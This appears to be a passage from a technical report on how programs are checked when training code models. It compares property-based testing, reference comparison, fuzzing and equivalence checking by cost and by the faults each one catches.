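Goldstein and colleagues studied this work before language models did much of it. In 2024 or earlier, they held 30 interviews at Jane Street, a financial technology company whose engineers use property-based testing heavily. Sixteen interviewees said that writing specifications slowed them down. One described the most common failure as "actually not knowing what properties to test". Several also found input generators tedious or laborious to write, especially for inputs with strict preconditions.

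The engineers mostly dealt with this by writing properties where they were easy to find. The most common kind, used by 17 engineers, compared a program with a reference, and 11 used round trips. Most of the engineers were experienced users, so people new to the method would probably find it harder. The study doesn't measure the hours they spent.

Reviewing properties seems easier than writing them. Eighteen interviewees valued properties in code review, and one contrasted a short property with thousands of lines of tests. But a reviewer can miss what a short property leaves out. Seven interviewees planted bugs to see whether their tests would catch them, while 11 admitted thinking too little about whether their tests were effective.

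The right reviewer depends on the oracle:

- A programmer who understands the task can review properties and their input generator.
- The reviewer of a reference and its comparison rules has to know the field's conventions, such as which signs a matrix factorization may return.
- For crash detection, a programmer familiar with the language's memory rules can usually tell whether a reported error is real.
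- A proof needs a formal specification, which usually takes a specialist to review. In Ma and colleagues' training data, the median specification was 16 lines for ordinary Dafny programs but 117 for changes to real Python projects.

Naziri and colleagues wrote each test harness in about 30 minutes with a language model's help. They needed only three, for databases, compilers and system software, because the two programs in each field could share one. Each harness only runs a program and returns its output. The 30 minutes doesn't include writing the generators, properties and oracles, which a model did, or the time people spent checking failures.

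Reviewing generators and properties can take longer than writing them once there are thousands of tasks. Chen, Yang and colleagues trained on 8,520 programming problems. Spending five minutes on the generator and properties for each problem would take 710 hours, or about 18 weeks of full-time work. Automatic tests on programs known to be right or wrong can limit this review to a random sample and the tasks with unexpected results.

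Training teams also avoid specification work by discarding tasks. *AceReason-Nemotron* and *Nemotron-Cascade* both exclude problems that need a special checker, such as those with several right answers.

### When the reference is free

In translation, optimization and refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does), the original program already defines the right behaviour and can serve as the reference. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) uses KernelBench this way, and its harness measures a kernel's speed only if the outputs match those of the supplied PyTorch version.

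The rest of the check still takes work. Translation needs a test harness that handles two languages and a way to discard inputs that cause undefined behavior, and optimization needs reliable timing. Refactoring usually takes the least work because both versions use the same language and often the same interface.

Bug fixes fall in between. The old program is wrong on some inputs but can still serve as a reference on the others, if someone can specify which inputs the fix should affect.

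When a task starts from a written description, someone has to write the reference, as EvalPlus's developers did, or find one, such as the accepted contest solutions in *Klear-CodeTest*. CodeV-R1's developers started from existing programs and had a model write the descriptions. Getting a reference this way takes almost no work, but the description then needs review instead of the reference.

### The methods compared

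The 5 seconds in the table is the time for 1,000 runs at 5 milliseconds each. The other figures come from the systems described earlier and vary widely with the program.

| Method | What it needs | Cost per program | Faults it finds | Faults it misses | Best use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed tests | Inputs and right outputs | Milliseconds for small functions, 35–80 s for contest programs | Errors on the chosen inputs | Errors on any other input | Reward, as the first stage |
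| Properties | Sound properties and a generator | 5 s | Wrong results that break a stated rule | Errors that no property covers | Reward, after trials on right and wrong programs |
| Comparison with a reference | A trusted program, a generator and comparison rules | 5.3 s, including a share of the reference's runs | Any difference that an input triggers | Rare cases and mistakes shared with the reference | Reward, especially when the reference is free |
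| Comparison among candidates | Several programs and a generator | 5 s | Mistakes that few candidates make | Mistakes that most candidates make | Choosing an answer, or penalizing programs that rarely agree |
| Coverage-guided fuzzing | A harness and seed inputs, plus sanitizers for memory errors | 1–10 minutes | Crashes, memory errors and faults in rarely used branches | Wrong answers, unless the harness checks outputs | Audit, with saved inputs for the reward |
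| Bounded equivalence checking | A reference and code that the solver supports | From 0.1 s to a limit of 10 minutes or more | Rare values within the size limit | Faults beyond the limit and in unsupported features | Audit, or a late reward stage for short programs |
| Model-written counterexamples | A reference, a language model and a validity check | Up to 21 model calls | Special cases visible in the candidate's code | Faults that the model overlooks | Audit of accepted programs |
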